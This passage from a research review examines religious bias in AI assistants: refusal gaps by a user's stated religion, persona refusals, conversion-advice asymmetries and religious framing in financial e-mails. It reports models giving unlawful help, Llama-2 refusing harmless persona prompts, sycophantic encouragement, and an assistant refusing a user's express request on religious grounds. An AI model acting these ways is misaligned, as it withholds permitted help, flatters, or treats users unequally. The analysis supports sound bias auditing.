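| China, GPT-4o | 57.2 | 53 | 58 |
| China, DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 57 | 62 |
| United States, GPT-4o | 57.2 | 57 | 61 |
| United States, o3-mini | 71.4 | 73 | 75 |

The estimates are rough. Rounding in the published figures could move both estimates in a row up or down together, by as much as four points for GPT-4o in China and one or two for o3-mini. The estimates also assume that more than half the replies were safe, as was true when no identity was given.

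In three of the four rows, models treated the non-religious user much like a user who disclosed nothing (the baseline), but treated the religious users differently. This suggests that models became more careful when a user mentioned a religion, rather than more willing to help the non-religious. The exception is GPT-4o in Chinese, where refusal rates for the religious users were close to the baseline and the rate for the non-religious user was below it.

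Even a clear rise above the baseline might have little to do with religion, because the researchers didn't design any condition as a placebo. However, they also sent every request with occupations, such as "As a bookkeeper", and these could serve as one. A single occupation would be a poor placebo, since higher-prestige occupations brought more safe replies, but the average over all the occupations would be a reasonable start.

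### Warmth in the model's reasoning

Wang and colleagues suggest that stereotypes explain some of the differences between groups. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they searched 100 of these reasoning texts for each identity in the Chinese setting for general statements about the group. They used a framework from social psychology that describes stereotypes by warmth (whether people see a group as friendly and moral) and competence (whether they see it as able and assertive).

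The researchers replaced the group's name with a placeholder and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each text. On a scale from −2 to +2, warmth averaged −0.12 for the non-religious user and between 0.70 and 0.97 for the five religions. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a non-religious person would have weaker moral expectations and then gave the unlawful help.

Across all the groups, which included 44 occupations, DeepSeek-R1 withheld help more often from those it described as warmer or more competent, and the link was stronger for warmth. Each extra point of warmth was associated with an increase of 0.664 in the log-odds of a safe reply, which roughly doubles the odds.

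This formula fits religion badly. The users from the five religions average about 0.94 points higher on warmth than the non-religious user. If competence were equal, that difference would raise the rate of safe replies from about 56% to 70%, but the actual gap was about five points instead of 14. The formula may fit occupations fairly well, which supplied most of the data, but explain little about religion.

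The direction of cause is also uncertain. A model that is about to decline a Buddhist's request may justify the refusal by writing that Buddhists value honesty. The rater would score that remark as warmth, even though it was a result of the refusal rather than a cause. To test the stereotype explanation, a researcher could ask the model about each group in a separate conversation and see whether the answers predict the gaps.

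### Which users are worse served

If an assistant refused Muslims more often when they asked about a rental deposit, Muslims would clearly be worse off. It is harder to say who is worse off when the help is unlawful. Wang and colleagues argue that such help harms the groups who receive more of it, because it exposes them to legal trouble, and that groups with less access to legal advice are especially at risk. A user who asked for the help might disagree. The victims of the crime are harmed whether or not the help benefits the user, and their religion is unknown.

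Li and colleagues point out more generally that users can suffer when an assistant refuses too readily or not readily enough. The same gap in refusals can therefore look like a disadvantage for either group. It is bias either way, because a user's religion should not affect whether an assistant helps them commit fraud.

The study can't show which group is worse served, because it contains almost no lawful requests. An assistant might withhold help with 62% of unlawful requests from religious users and 57% from non-religious users. If it also refuses 8% of religious users' lawful but suspicious-sounding questions and 5% of non-religious users', it is more suspicious of religious users, who lose legitimate help as a result. If it refuses 5% of these questions from both groups, it is better at recognising unlawful requests when the user is religious, and religious users lose no more legitimate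 help than non-religious users.

Some of the requests may be less clearly unlawful than the study assumes. Human checkers agreed that 98% of a sample of the American requests were unlawful, but only 91% of the Chinese ones. The benchmark also includes requests for excuses such as self-defence or ignorance of the law. Most of these seek a false story, but a real defendant could ask something very similar for a legitimate reason, and a refusal would serve that person worse.

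Criminals could also exploit a gap of this kind. Wang and colleagues warn that people could claim whichever identity gets the most help. With gaps of three to five points, changing the stated religion would rarely change whether the assistant refuses.

### Models told to speak as a religious person

The largest refusal gaps by religion come from experiments that assigned a persona to the model. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (*Divine LLaMAs*, 2024) told seven models to adopt personas such as a devout Muslim, a practising Hindu or a cultural Catholic. They then described an event, such as the death of a grandmother, and asked for the main emotion the persona would feel. The events came from 7,586 survey answers in which people recalled emotional moments in their own lives.

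Meta's Llama-2-13B, released in 2023, refused 55.6% of the prompts with a Jewish persona and 31.8% of those with a Muslim one. The paper's rates for Protestant, Hindu and Catholic personas are between 6% and 9%, and the Llama 2 models almost never refused to speak as a non-religious person. A question about grief is harmless whichever persona answers it, so these refusals served no purpose.

The problem was already disappearing when the paper came out. Llama-3-8B refused 7.7% of prompts with a Jewish persona and 7.4% with a Muslim one, Llama-3-70B refused less than 0.1% with either, and GPT-4o refused none. Model size alone doesn't explain the change, because Llama-2-13B refused more than the smaller Llama-2-7B, while Llama-2-70B refused few prompts for any religion.

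The refusals of Jewish and Muslim personas may have come from caution about stereotypes, and that caution had some basis. When Llama-3-8B did answer as a Jewish persona, the word it gave most often as an emotion was *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining.

In a later study, *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this, if any, came from the persona. They tested 16 openly available models with 15 personas, five of which were Jewish, Christian, Muslim, atheist and simply religious. The prompts asked how such a person would classify a text, for instance whether a Muslim would find it offensive. They also varied the task and the wording, and included prompts without a persona.

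Across models, the refusal rate was 8.3% with a Muslim persona, 5.6% with a Christian one and 4.5% with an atheist one. But most models rarely refused anything, so a few produced most of the gap. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, then the persona, then the wording. On average, models refused 14.7% of the prompts about offensiveness and only 1.4% of those about whether one sentence follows logically from another.

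A raw refusal rate can be misleading unless it is compared with the rate for prompts without a persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of prompts with a persona, but it refused about 75% without one. Qwen1.5-32B refused only 17.3% with a persona and none without, so the persona had a larger effect on Qwen despite its lower refusal rate. The researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated persona effects.

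### Requests that attack a religious group

For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) collected 800 templates for toxic requests, such as asking for a joke that mocks a group, and varied only the target group. The ten religious groups were atheists, Bahá'ís, Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims, Sikhs and Taoists. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B each received every version.

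All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Among religious groups, atheists and Christians had the next two lowest refusal rates in every model. Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one word.

The researchers sorted the replies into refusals, partial refusals (which did what the user asked but added a disclaimer) and compliance. Judged against two human raters, their automatic method identified full refusals very reliably but often confused compliance with partial refusal. The ranking of refusals is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of how often models complied without reservation. The researchers sent each request only once, but three models from different companies showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to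 chance.

Here, a high refusal rate is good for the group. If all 800 requests deserve a refusal, the models protected Jews and Muslims better than Taoists, atheists and Christians. Someone who read "models refuse Muslims more" without knowing the design could easily conclude that the models treated Muslims worse.

Whether the gap is bias depends on whether the requests are equally harmful after the group changes. One template asks for a news report that blames a group for the world's conflicts. A report blaming Jews repeats an old conspiracy theory that has led to violence, while one blaming Taoists is just strange. Extra caution with some versions may therefore be justified.

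Khorramrouz and Levy think a model should judge a request by its content and intent, not by the group it names. Their view is most convincing for plain insults, which mean much the same whoever the target is. The meaning of other requests may depend more on the target. To account for this, people could rate the harm of each version without seeing the replies, and an auditor could then compare refusals among versions with equal ratings. The same difficulty arises with moderation tools, which judge posts instead of answering requests.

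### The same two groups in different roles

Several of these experiments found the most refusals for Jews and Muslims. Models most often withheld unlawful help from Jewish and Muslim American users, Llama-2-13B most often refused to speak as a Jew or Muslim, and three models most often refused to attack these groups. One possible explanation is that the words "Jewish" and "Muslim" themselves make models cautious. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues note that language research has mostly discussed religion in connection with toxic content such as antisemitism and Islamophobia. If safety training has the same emphasis, a model might learn to associate these words with requests it should refuse, and then refuse harmless requests that contain them.

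The evidence for this is mixed. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, models refused White personas almost as often as Black ones, which suggests that naming a race was enough to trigger refusals, whether or not the group was a minority. But GPT-4o refused no religious personas, while it refused attacks on Jews and Muslims more often than attacks on others, so it could evidently distinguish a speaker from a target. Muslims also ranked low for refusals among the religious users in the Chinese requests.

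An auditor could test whether the word "Muslim" itself triggers refusals by changing whom it describes in an otherwise identical request. In one version the user is Muslim, in another the user asks for advice in the voice of a Muslim character, and in a third the user mentions that a Muslim neighbour recommended the assistant. If refusals rise equally in all three, the model is reacting to the word, but if they rise only in the first, it is treating Muslim users differently.

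## Advice to users who are thinking of changing religion

An assistant can answer a question in full and still push the user towards one choice. In a study published in May 2026, Israelsen and colleagues looked for this in advice about changing religion. They asked each model about moving from one religion to another, then about the reverse move, and compared how encouraging the replies were.

### One question in 182 versions

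The simulated user writes, "I have been [RELIGION A] for my entire life ..." The models received no user profile, chat history or special instructions.

The researchers used 14 identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni Muslim, Shia Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. A user can leave each of these for any of the other 13, which gives 182 conversions, or 91 pairs of opposite conversions. Twenty models from American, European and Chinese companies answered each version once, producing 3,640 replies.

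GPT 5.4 scored how encouraging each reply was, from 1 to 7, with 4 for a balanced reply. Israelsen and colleagues were looking for models that support leaving one religion but not another. They don't require a score of 4, because they consider it coherent for an assistant either to urge everyone to think carefully or to support everyone's choice.

### Supportiveness and asymmetry

For a given model, let *J*(*r*) be the average score when users want to join religion *r*, and *L*(*r*) the average score when they want to leave it. With *R* religions, the two main measures are

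Supportiveness = (1/*R*) × Σ [*J*(*r*) + *L*(*r*) − 8]

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J*(*r*) − *L*(*r*)|

Supportiveness measures whether a model tends to encourage changes of religion in general. The 8 is twice the midpoint of the scale, so a model that averages 4 scores zero on supportiveness. Asymmetry is the average size of the gap between a model's scores for joining and leaving a religion, regardless of which is higher.

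Suppose there are only two religions, A and B, and a model's replies score 6 for moving from A to B and 3 for moving from B to A. The first reply counts both as joining B and as leaving A, so *J*(B) and *L*(A) are 6, while *J*(A) and *L*(B) are 3.

Supportiveness = [(3 + 6 − 8) + (6 + 3 − 8)] / 2 = 1

Asymmetry = (|3 − 6| + |6 − 3|) / 2 = 3

This model is mildly supportive overall but much more supportive of B. Its average score is 4.5, half a point above the midpoint. Israelsen and colleagues describe supportiveness as the average distance from the midpoint, but their formula counts each reply twice, which doubles the result. A model that scored 2 in both directions would have a supportiveness of −4 and an asymmetry of zero.

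With three or more religions, the asymmetry measure can miss uneven treatment because it detects a general preference for a religion, not every difference between two directions of conversion. For example, a model might score 6 for moving from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and 2 for each of the reverse moves. Every religion then averages 4 for joining and 4 for leaving, so asymmetry is zero, even though reversing any conversion changes the score by four points.

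Chance also keeps asymmetry above zero, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so random gaps can't cancel out. If a model's scores typically varied by half a point from run to run, it would have an asymmetry of about 0.8 × 0.5 × √(2/13) ≈ 0.16 even if it had no preferences. The finding that all 20 models were asymmetric is therefore weak evidence of preferences by itself. The size of the gaps and whether the models lean the same way are better evidence.

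### Which changes the models encouraged

Averaged over the 20 models, the most favoured identities were Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh, with joining scored higher than leaving. Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics were the least favoured. Every model leaned towards Catholicism and away from the Jehovah's Witnesses. If each model's lean were a coin toss, all 20 would lean the same way on a given religion about once in 500,000 tries.

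The odds that a model encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 103% higher for atheists. The odds that it encouraged joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, but only 17% lower for atheists. Atheism therefore ranks low mainly because models readily support people who want to leave it. The models generally supported moves both into and out of atheism and agnosticism. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) ranked the identities only by how often models encouraged joining, which explains why its headline looks like the opposite finding.

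For nine of the 14 identities, no large majority of models leaned the same way. Buddhism is about even on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Islam is also close to even on average, but that average is a poor guide to what a user of Grok or OpenAI's GPT would read. According to RNS's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026), Grok leaned against Muslims and GPT leaned towards them.

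Grok 4.20 was by far the most asymmetric model. A Catholic drawn to Buddhism got a reply that Catholics can meditate without leaving their faith, along with a warning against "spiritual tourism". A Buddhist drawn to Catholicism got a reply that the feeling "may be what Christians call grace". The judge gave the first reply a 2 and the second a 7.

Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion, while all the others tended to encourage them. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may come from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A model whose average bias is modest can still react strongly to one religion. A press release from BYU, where most of the researchers work, named Anthropic's and Meta's models as the least biased, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned would-be Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies, shunning and deaths from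 refused blood transfusions. Human raters found four of these replies more discouraging than anything else they read.

Some replies seemed to encourage conversion. When an agnostic was drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 replied as though it were a member of the church itself and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn. Israelsen and colleagues write that no model actively advocated religious change, which is hard to reconcile with that reply.

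The researchers also worked out how much of the variance in the scores, a measure of how widely they differ, came from each source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Religion | 30.2% |
| Model | 14.8% |
| Interaction of religion and model | 21.1% |
| Residual | 34.0% |

The interaction is the part that arises because models favour different religions. The residual is the part the other three rows don't explain. Because each model answered each version only once, the residual mixes chance with reactions to particular combinations, such as a model that responds warmly to Hindus becoming Buddhists but coolly to other converts to Buddhism.

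Israelsen and colleagues think the differences between models are too large to come only from the text the models first learned from, and that later training must play a crucial role. They didn't test this. David Wingate, the academic lead of the consortium behind the study but not an author, made a compatible guess in an interview with Sinai and Synapses. He thinks companies corrected early hostility to Jews and Muslims because people complained, and that nobody checked for the same problem with Jehovah's Witnesses.

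### Repetition and wording

One reply per version is not enough to judge any single pair, so Grok's 2 and 7 might have been closer together on another run. The averages are more reliable because each *J*(*r*) is based on 13 replies for one model and 260 for all the models together. The researchers also ran six of the models ten times and report that the patterns recurred with little variation.

To test whether the wording affected the results, the researchers tried versions of the prompt in which the user had already decided to convert, had never been very attached to the old religion, or had a family that would support any choice. These changes moved the scores, but the religions stayed in roughly the same relative positions.

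This test covered only three models and four identities (Catholic, Jewish, atheist and Jehovah's Witness). Three of the four come from the ends of the ranking, where a score can shift quite a bit without changing the order. The test is less reassuring about Sikhs and Bahá'ís, whom it left out, and about religions near the middle.

### The judge's scores beside the human ones

GPT 5.4 was both the judge and one of the 20 models, so it scored its own replies. The researchers chose it from six candidates because it ranked best on two tests combined: how consistently it scored the same reply when scoring it again, and how closely its scores matched those of the other candidates. But models' scores can match because the models share the same attitudes.

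A judge model might well rate its own tone as neutral. GPT 5.4, the judge, wrote four of the 28 replies that people also scored. Its scores and theirs both average about 4.3 on those four, which shows no sign of this bias, but four replies are too few to rule it out.

It matters more that the religions were not hidden from the judge, GPT 5.4, and that its instructions described the task as evaluating a reply "for bias". A judge biased against Jehovah's Witnesses could make 20 different models appear to agree. The human scores suggest that judge bias is not the main explanation. The seven replies (of 28) about becoming a Jehovah's Witness averaged 1.9 from the judge and 2.2 from the human raters. However, the raters belonged to the research group and also had bias in mind.

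The judge's scores seem more extreme than people's. Replies that it scored 6 or 7 averaged about 5.6 among the human raters, and replies that it scored 2 averaged 3.1. Part of this difference comes from the sampling. The researchers picked four replies at each of the judge's seven scores, so the extreme groups will include some replies that the judge had scored too high or too low. Still, Grok's encouraging reply to the Buddhist also said "Don't rush" and listed things the user might miss about Buddhism, so a 7 seems too high.

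Sampling evenly across the scale also makes the judge look more reliable than it would on typical replies, because agreeing on the order of replies is easier when they range from 1 to 7 than when they cluster around 4. If the true spread in the full data were half as wide, the same errors would reduce the reported agreement of 0.90 to about 0.69.

None of the 28 replies came from Grok, the most asymmetric model, so nobody checked the judge's scores for it. Six came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Israelsen and colleagues say that the judge, GPT 5.4, tended to read Gemini's praise for blending faiths as discouragement, but their table of scores shows the opposite. The judge gave a 7 to a Gemini reply that called a Hindu's move to the Bahá'í faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution", while the raters averaged 5.7. For a similar reply to a Buddhist drawn to agnosticism, the scores were 6 and 4.7. The judge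 rated the blending replies as more encouraging than people did, so it may have overstated Gemini's support for moves between faiths that mix easily.

### What else changes when the direction changes

Reversing the direction of a conversion changes the question as well as the user's identity. A Hindu who wants to become Catholic and a Catholic who wants to become Hindu are asking about joining different religions, so a good adviser might answer them differently without preferring either religion. By contrast, a Muslim and a Christian who ask about a rental deposit are asking the same question.

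Israelsen and colleagues point out that some religions do not accept converts, and an assistant that mentions this is being accurate. Religions also differ in exclusivity. People can often add Buddhist meditation to their existing faith, but they have to give that faith up to become a Jehovah's Witness. The phrase "for my entire life" also means different things depending on the user's religious identity, since a lifelong Jew may be describing ancestry as well as belief, and a lifelong agnostic usually has no congregation to leave.

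Former Jehovah's Witnesses may lose contact with their families, but this risk is a less convincing excuse for the result on that group. It is a reason for caution both with people who want to leave and with people who want to join, since those who join may later change their minds. A model that responded only to this risk would give low support in both directions. The models gave low support for joining and high support for leaving, so something else must also have influenced them, perhaps a view that members are better off outside.

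Some comparisons within the data come closer to a first-person audit. When a Catholic and a Sunni Muslim both want to become Buddhist, only the user's current religion differs. Comparing *L*(*r*) for two religions averages over many such cases, while comparing *J*(*r*) shows how the models respond to the religions as destinations. Asymmetry is the difference between *L*(*r*) and *J*(*r*), so it mixes the model's response to the user with its response to the religion under discussion. A prompt that says only "I am feeling drawn toward becoming Catholic" would help separate the two by providing a baseline in which the user's current religion is not disclosed.

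### From "asymmetry" to "bias"

Because religions differ in these ways, Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the asymmetries amount to religious bias. But Christian, in *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths*, quotes them as calling current model behaviour "unsatisfactory".

Many accounts of the study used the word "bias" anyway. RNS put it in its headline, Deseret News reported "clear and consistent bias", and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) described a "strong positive bias" towards three faiths. BYU's press release had already announced "clear and consistent biases" on the day the consortium presented its research, together with a study of how rarely models mention religion. Slides from the consortium, CEFE-AI (2026), repeat a sentence from the paper's summary but change "consistent asymmetries" to "consistent bias". Christian kept the original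 term, and *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) said that AI can treat conversions "unevenly".

Axios reported that the models were "steering users", but the study had no real users, so it can't show whether anyone would change their mind. One of the researchers did find persuasive techniques in all 28 replies that people rated. These included suggestions to read scripture or speak to a religious leader, which almost any helpful reply would contain.

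Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that anyone could compile a list of grievances about any religion, so a model that does this for Jehovah's Witnesses but praises Catholicism is unfair. He wants "zero bias", and in BYU Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026) he says neutrality should be the standard. He has a point, since a model can treat a religion unfairly by choosing which facts to mention, even if they are all true.

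But when the interviewer raises Scientology, Wingate also accepts that an honest answer acknowledges controversy about a religion. If some religions have more serious controversies than others, honest replies will not all sound equally encouraging, and a model could only get equal scores by leaving out some facts or exaggerating others. A single score for encouragement also cannot show whether a model mentions a given drawback, such as the risk of losing one's family, for every religion that has it, and to people leaving as well as people joining. It would be fairer to check for this directly.

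The disagreements between models are stronger evidence of bias than the average ranking. When all 20 models discourage people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses, they could be responding to the same real drawbacks. That defence is much harder to make for Buddhism. If Gemini favours joining it and Grok favours leaving it, the facts about Buddhism can hardly justify both positions, because its demands on converts are the same whichever assistant the user asks.

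## Financial advice, and when adapting to a user's religion is bias

Most questions about money have the same answer whatever the user's religion, but interest is an important exception. Islamic finance prohibits it (*riba*), so an ordinary mortgage that suits a Christian may be unacceptable to an observant Muslim. An assistant that recommends the same mortgage to both treats them equally but may help only one of them. Researchers disagree about whether giving both the same recommendation is fair, which affects what they count as bias.

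### Sixteen e-mails about global stocks

Khan and Umer (2025), in *Sacred or Secular?*, asked ChatGPT to write a short e-mail from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, and ChatGPT wrote one e-mail for each of the 16 pairings. They ran every prompt that named a religion in a separate private browser window so that earlier requests could not influence the result.

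They compared the e-mails' tone, content and phrasing, counting religious terms as explicit bias and wording with only religious overtones as implicit bias. By this standard, eight of the 16 e-mails were biased. Three of the eight went to a client of the adviser's own religion. The Christian client's e-mail cited a Bible verse about spreading money across several ventures, the Hindu client's mentioned detachment and *karma*, and the Muslim client's discussed shares that comply with Sharia (Islamic law) and avoid alcohol and gambling. In the other five, the adviser and client did not share a stated religion. For example, a Christian adviser cited the same Bible verse to a client whose religion the prompt had not mentioned.

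The total of eight biased e-mails depends on some fine judgements. Khan and Umer counted two e-mails as implicitly biased because they mentioned investments that fit "your values". They did not count the Muslim adviser's e-mail to a Hindu client, which used almost the same words, or an e-mail to a Christian client that ended with "Blessings". Including both would raise the total to ten. Excluding the two e-mails counted for mentioning values, which a secular adviser might also mention, would lower it to six. A second run could also have changed the total, since there was only one e-mail per pairing.

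### A larger test with three models

Khan and Umer repeated the experiment with two colleagues in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*. They kept the 16 pairings and the stock prompt, and added prompts about buying a house and buying life insurance. Three researchers each ran all 48 prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which produced 432 e-mails. One ran them in the United States and another in Japan in May 2025, and the third ran them in the United States about a month later. They used the free versions, which the companies have since replaced.

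The researchers coded whether the adviser and client in each e-mail shared a religion, whether any religious content was explicit (*halal*, "stewardship", *dharma*) or implicit ("values", "planting seeds"), and whether that content drew on the adviser's religion, the client's or both. Each researcher coded the e-mails independently, and they settled disagreements in a meeting.

| Model | No bias | Implicit bias | Explicit bias |
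|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini | 13% | 4% | 83% |
| Grok | 18% | 10% | 72% |

Even these low shares of unbiased e-mails overstate how well the models did, because 27 of the 432 e-mails answered prompts that mentioned no religion. None of those 27 contained any religious content. The published percentages imply about 66 unbiased e-mails in total, so the 27 make up roughly 40% of them. When the prompt named at least one religion, only about one e-mail in ten left religion out.

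About 18% of the e-mails on stocks were unbiased, compared with half in the earlier study. Newer versions of ChatGPT, the two additional models or a stricter reading by the coders could each explain the drop. Life insurance had the lowest share of unbiased e-mails, at 12.5%. The researchers suggest that death and family duty prompt religious language more readily than investment returns do, but the differences between the three decisions were mostly too small to rule out chance.

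The evidence for a difference between models is stronger. On a scale where 0 means no bias, 1 implicit bias and 2 explicit bias, Gemini scored 0.16 points higher than Grok. The standard error of that difference was about 0.09 in the simplest analysis and 0.06 once the researchers accounted for the pairing of adviser and client. Matching the requests reduced the standard error in a similar way in the worked example of refusals. The third researcher's e-mails scored 0.15 points lower than the first's, which the researchers interpret as a decline in bias over a month. That result is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

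### Whose religion the e-mails tested

The user in these experiments asks for the e-mail, and the prompt describes the adviser and the client, so the design is mostly a third-person audit. A user who was the adviser might recognise the situation, but nobody in it asks for financial advice and receives it.

The four pairings with an adviser of no stated religion come closest to testing how a model treats clients. In the 2025 study, the e-mails for these pairings had almost no religious content. The Muslim client's e-mail had no Islamic content, and the only clear sign of religion in the Christian client's e-mail was "Blessings". ChatGPT mentioned Islamic finance only when both the adviser and the client were Muslim. The later study did find cases of a model adapting to the client's religion alone. For example, Grok suggested Sharia-compliant investments to a Muslim client.

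Much of the bias the researchers counted came from the adviser's stated religion. When a religious adviser wrote to a client whose religion was not stated, the adviser's faith appeared in the e-mails for 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, decision and model. The researchers call this problematic because the e-mail assumes that the client shares the adviser's faith. A bank would get complaints if its staff sent Bible verses to strangers. But the prompt asked for an e-mail from a Christian adviser, and a writer given that detail would reasonably assume that the e-mail should reflect it.

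The auditor could add a placebo disclosure by asking for an e-mail from "a financial adviser who runs marathons" and counting how often the e-mail compares investing to long-distance running. If the comparison appears about as often as the Bible verses do, the models are using whatever detail the prompt supplies, and religion has no special effect.

The researchers defend giving the adviser a religion by citing real settings where it matters, such as mosques in Pakistan that offer Islamic savings accounts. This is a good reason to study advisers, but it doesn't make the results informative about how ChatGPT answers a user who types "I'm Muslim" and asks about a pension.

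### Decision bias and framing bias

The 2026 study distinguishes two ways advice can differ. Decision bias changes the recommendation, for instance by steering one client towards shares and another towards savings. Framing bias keeps the recommendation but changes the language around it, such as its tone, moral appeals or cultural references. The researchers focused on framing bias and describe decision bias as outside their study.

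Their prompts left little room for decision bias anyway. Every e-mail had to explain why the client should invest, buy a house or take out insurance, so no client could be told that renting was better.

The coding scheme also classes both "Blessings" at the end of an e-mail and "Sharia-compliant" as religious language, under framing. Only the second affects what the client buys, because it points to a different set of funds with their own costs and returns. The researchers also observe that advice to Muslim clients tended to leave out non-Islamic investments. That would be decision bias by their own definition, but they don't report how often it happened.

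An auditor could separate differences in substance from differences in framing by listing which product each client would buy, how much they would spend and whom they would call if they followed the advice. If the lists match, any remaining difference is framing.

In the 432 e-mails, the models tended to address Hindu and Muslim clients deferentially ("you may wish to consider") and Christian clients more firmly ("you should"). Clients might be more likely to act on the firmer version, but the researchers did not test this. The pattern itself also needs confirmation, because they identified it with help from ChatGPT, one of the models under study.

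### Religion only when the user asks

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* recommends a "neutral-by-default, explicit-opt-in approach to religious framing". Under this approach, an assistant would leave religion out of financial advice until the client chose to include it, perhaps through a setting. The researchers also want regulators to treat religious neutrality as a test of fairness, as they already do with racial and gender neutrality.

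Their main reason is that financial advisers have a duty to serve the client's interests, and clients expect them to be impartial. Khan and Umer add that many people identify with a religion without following it in money matters. Such a client might find religious advice irrelevant or intrusive. It could also cost the client money if the assistant leaves out a cheaper product because it assumes the client would refuse it.

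Research on financial products gives some support to this caution. Most of the studies the paper reviews on Islamic home finance in Malaysia found that religion increased demand for it. Results for Islamic life insurance were mixed, with a clear effect in some groups and none in others. A person's affiliation is therefore an imperfect guide to what they will buy, as it was to how devout Valfort's job applicants seemed.

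What counts as asking for religious tailoring is less clear. The paper accepts tailoring based on preferences the client has explicitly provided. "I'm Muslim" states an identity, not a preference, and the researchers did not treat the client's identity in their prompts as permission. This seems too strict when a user volunteers their religion in a question about a loan, since they probably mentioned it for a reason.

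A neutral default also favours some clients over others. Standard products charge or pay interest, so advice that mentions only those products doesn't suit people who avoid interest. Khan and Umer partly concede this, noting that advice based on Islamic finance can help the many Muslim investors who look for it.

### Adapting to what the user believes

Other researchers treat adaptation as part of good advice and test whether assistants adapt. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,936 questions whose best answer depends on something the user revealed in an earlier, unrelated conversation, such as their age, country, health or religion. In one case, a user who had previously mentioned "my neighborhood masjid" (a mosque) asked for interesting tacos to try. Gemini suggested a recipe with beer batter, and the judge model marked the reply as wrong.

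For questions about religion, the judge receives the user's religion and decides whether the reply fits the likely norms of a person of that faith. The reply can pass without mentioning religion. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed when the model saw only the question, when it also saw the earlier conversation that contained the clue, and when it also saw a plain statement of the user's religion.

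| Model | Question only | With the clue | With religion stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 16.5 | 41.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.0 | 65.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 58.2 | 98.9 |

The models adapted almost perfectly when given the user's religion, but much less well when they had to infer it. The scores in the first column are low partly because the researchers chose questions for which a generic answer would be inadequate. The published percentages imply that only 91 of the questions concerned religion, so small differences between models mean little.

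LUCid's judge requires only that a reply avoid conflict with the user's religion. An assistant could therefore score well without treating users differently, provided that its advice suited everyone. A recipe for bean tacos, for example, would pass for both a Muslim and a Christian. Suiting everyone is harder with mortgages, because the cheapest option for one buyer may be forbidden by another's religion.

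The weakness of the approach is that it relies on what is "likely". Okite and colleagues invented the users, so they could decide that the one with the neighbourhood mosque was Muslim and followed Islamic dietary rules. A real assistant would have to guess both and could be wrong, since some people who live near a mosque are not Muslim and some Muslims drink beer. The researchers' example of a good reply handles this better. When a user who had mentioned children practising *surahs* (chapters of the Quran) asked about clothes for summer exercise, Gemini's suggestions included sports hijabs, introduced with "If you wear a hijab".

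In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) go further and ask whether an assistant's advice makes a Muslim user a better Muslim. They wrote 140 scenarios based on a thirteenth-century collection of Islamic texts about virtues and vices. Most describe problems anyone might have, such as a colleague taking credit for one's work, while 42 depend on specifically Islamic matters, including interest. After the assistant's first reply, the user pushes back, for example by asking it to leave religion out. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rate the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent) against the texts for that scenario.

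In the benchmark's version of a first-person audit, each scenario appears once with no statement about the user's faith and once with a statement that the user is a practising Muslim. The scores below are for the reply after the user pushes back.

| Assistant | Faith unstated | Faith stated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.43 |
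| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.55 |
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.05 |

On scenarios with no Islamic content, general-purpose assistants cited the Quran or the sayings of the Prophet in at most 4% of first replies when the user's faith was unstated, and in 64–98% when the user was a practising Muslim. Ansari's replies changed little, because it is built for Muslims and assumes that its users are Muslim.

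Kadous and Olsen call the difference in scores a "recognition gap" and regard it as a loss to Muslims whom the assistant fails to recognise. Someone who wanted neutral advice would see the same difference as evidence of heavy religious framing. The experiment has no Christian version and no placebo, so it cannot show whether assistants adapt as readily to other faiths. The judges gave the same rating only 66% of the time, and no Islamic scholars had yet reviewed the scenarios.

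One case shows a disagreement within this approach. A user who has said she is a practising Muslim wants to wear hair extensions, which the texts forbid, to a wedding. She then asks the assistant to leave religion aside and say which pieces look most natural. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined on the grounds that she had brought up her faith herself, and it received the top score. Qwen3-235B gave her the practical advice she wanted and received the lowest score.

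A human adviser who adapts to a client's commitments would presumably let the client state them. The judges in JaleesBench instead apply the commitments of the tradition, even against the user's express wishes. An assistant that followed this standard for finance might refuse to compare ordinary mortgages for a Muslim who asked for the comparison, and would then give Muslims less help than Christians.

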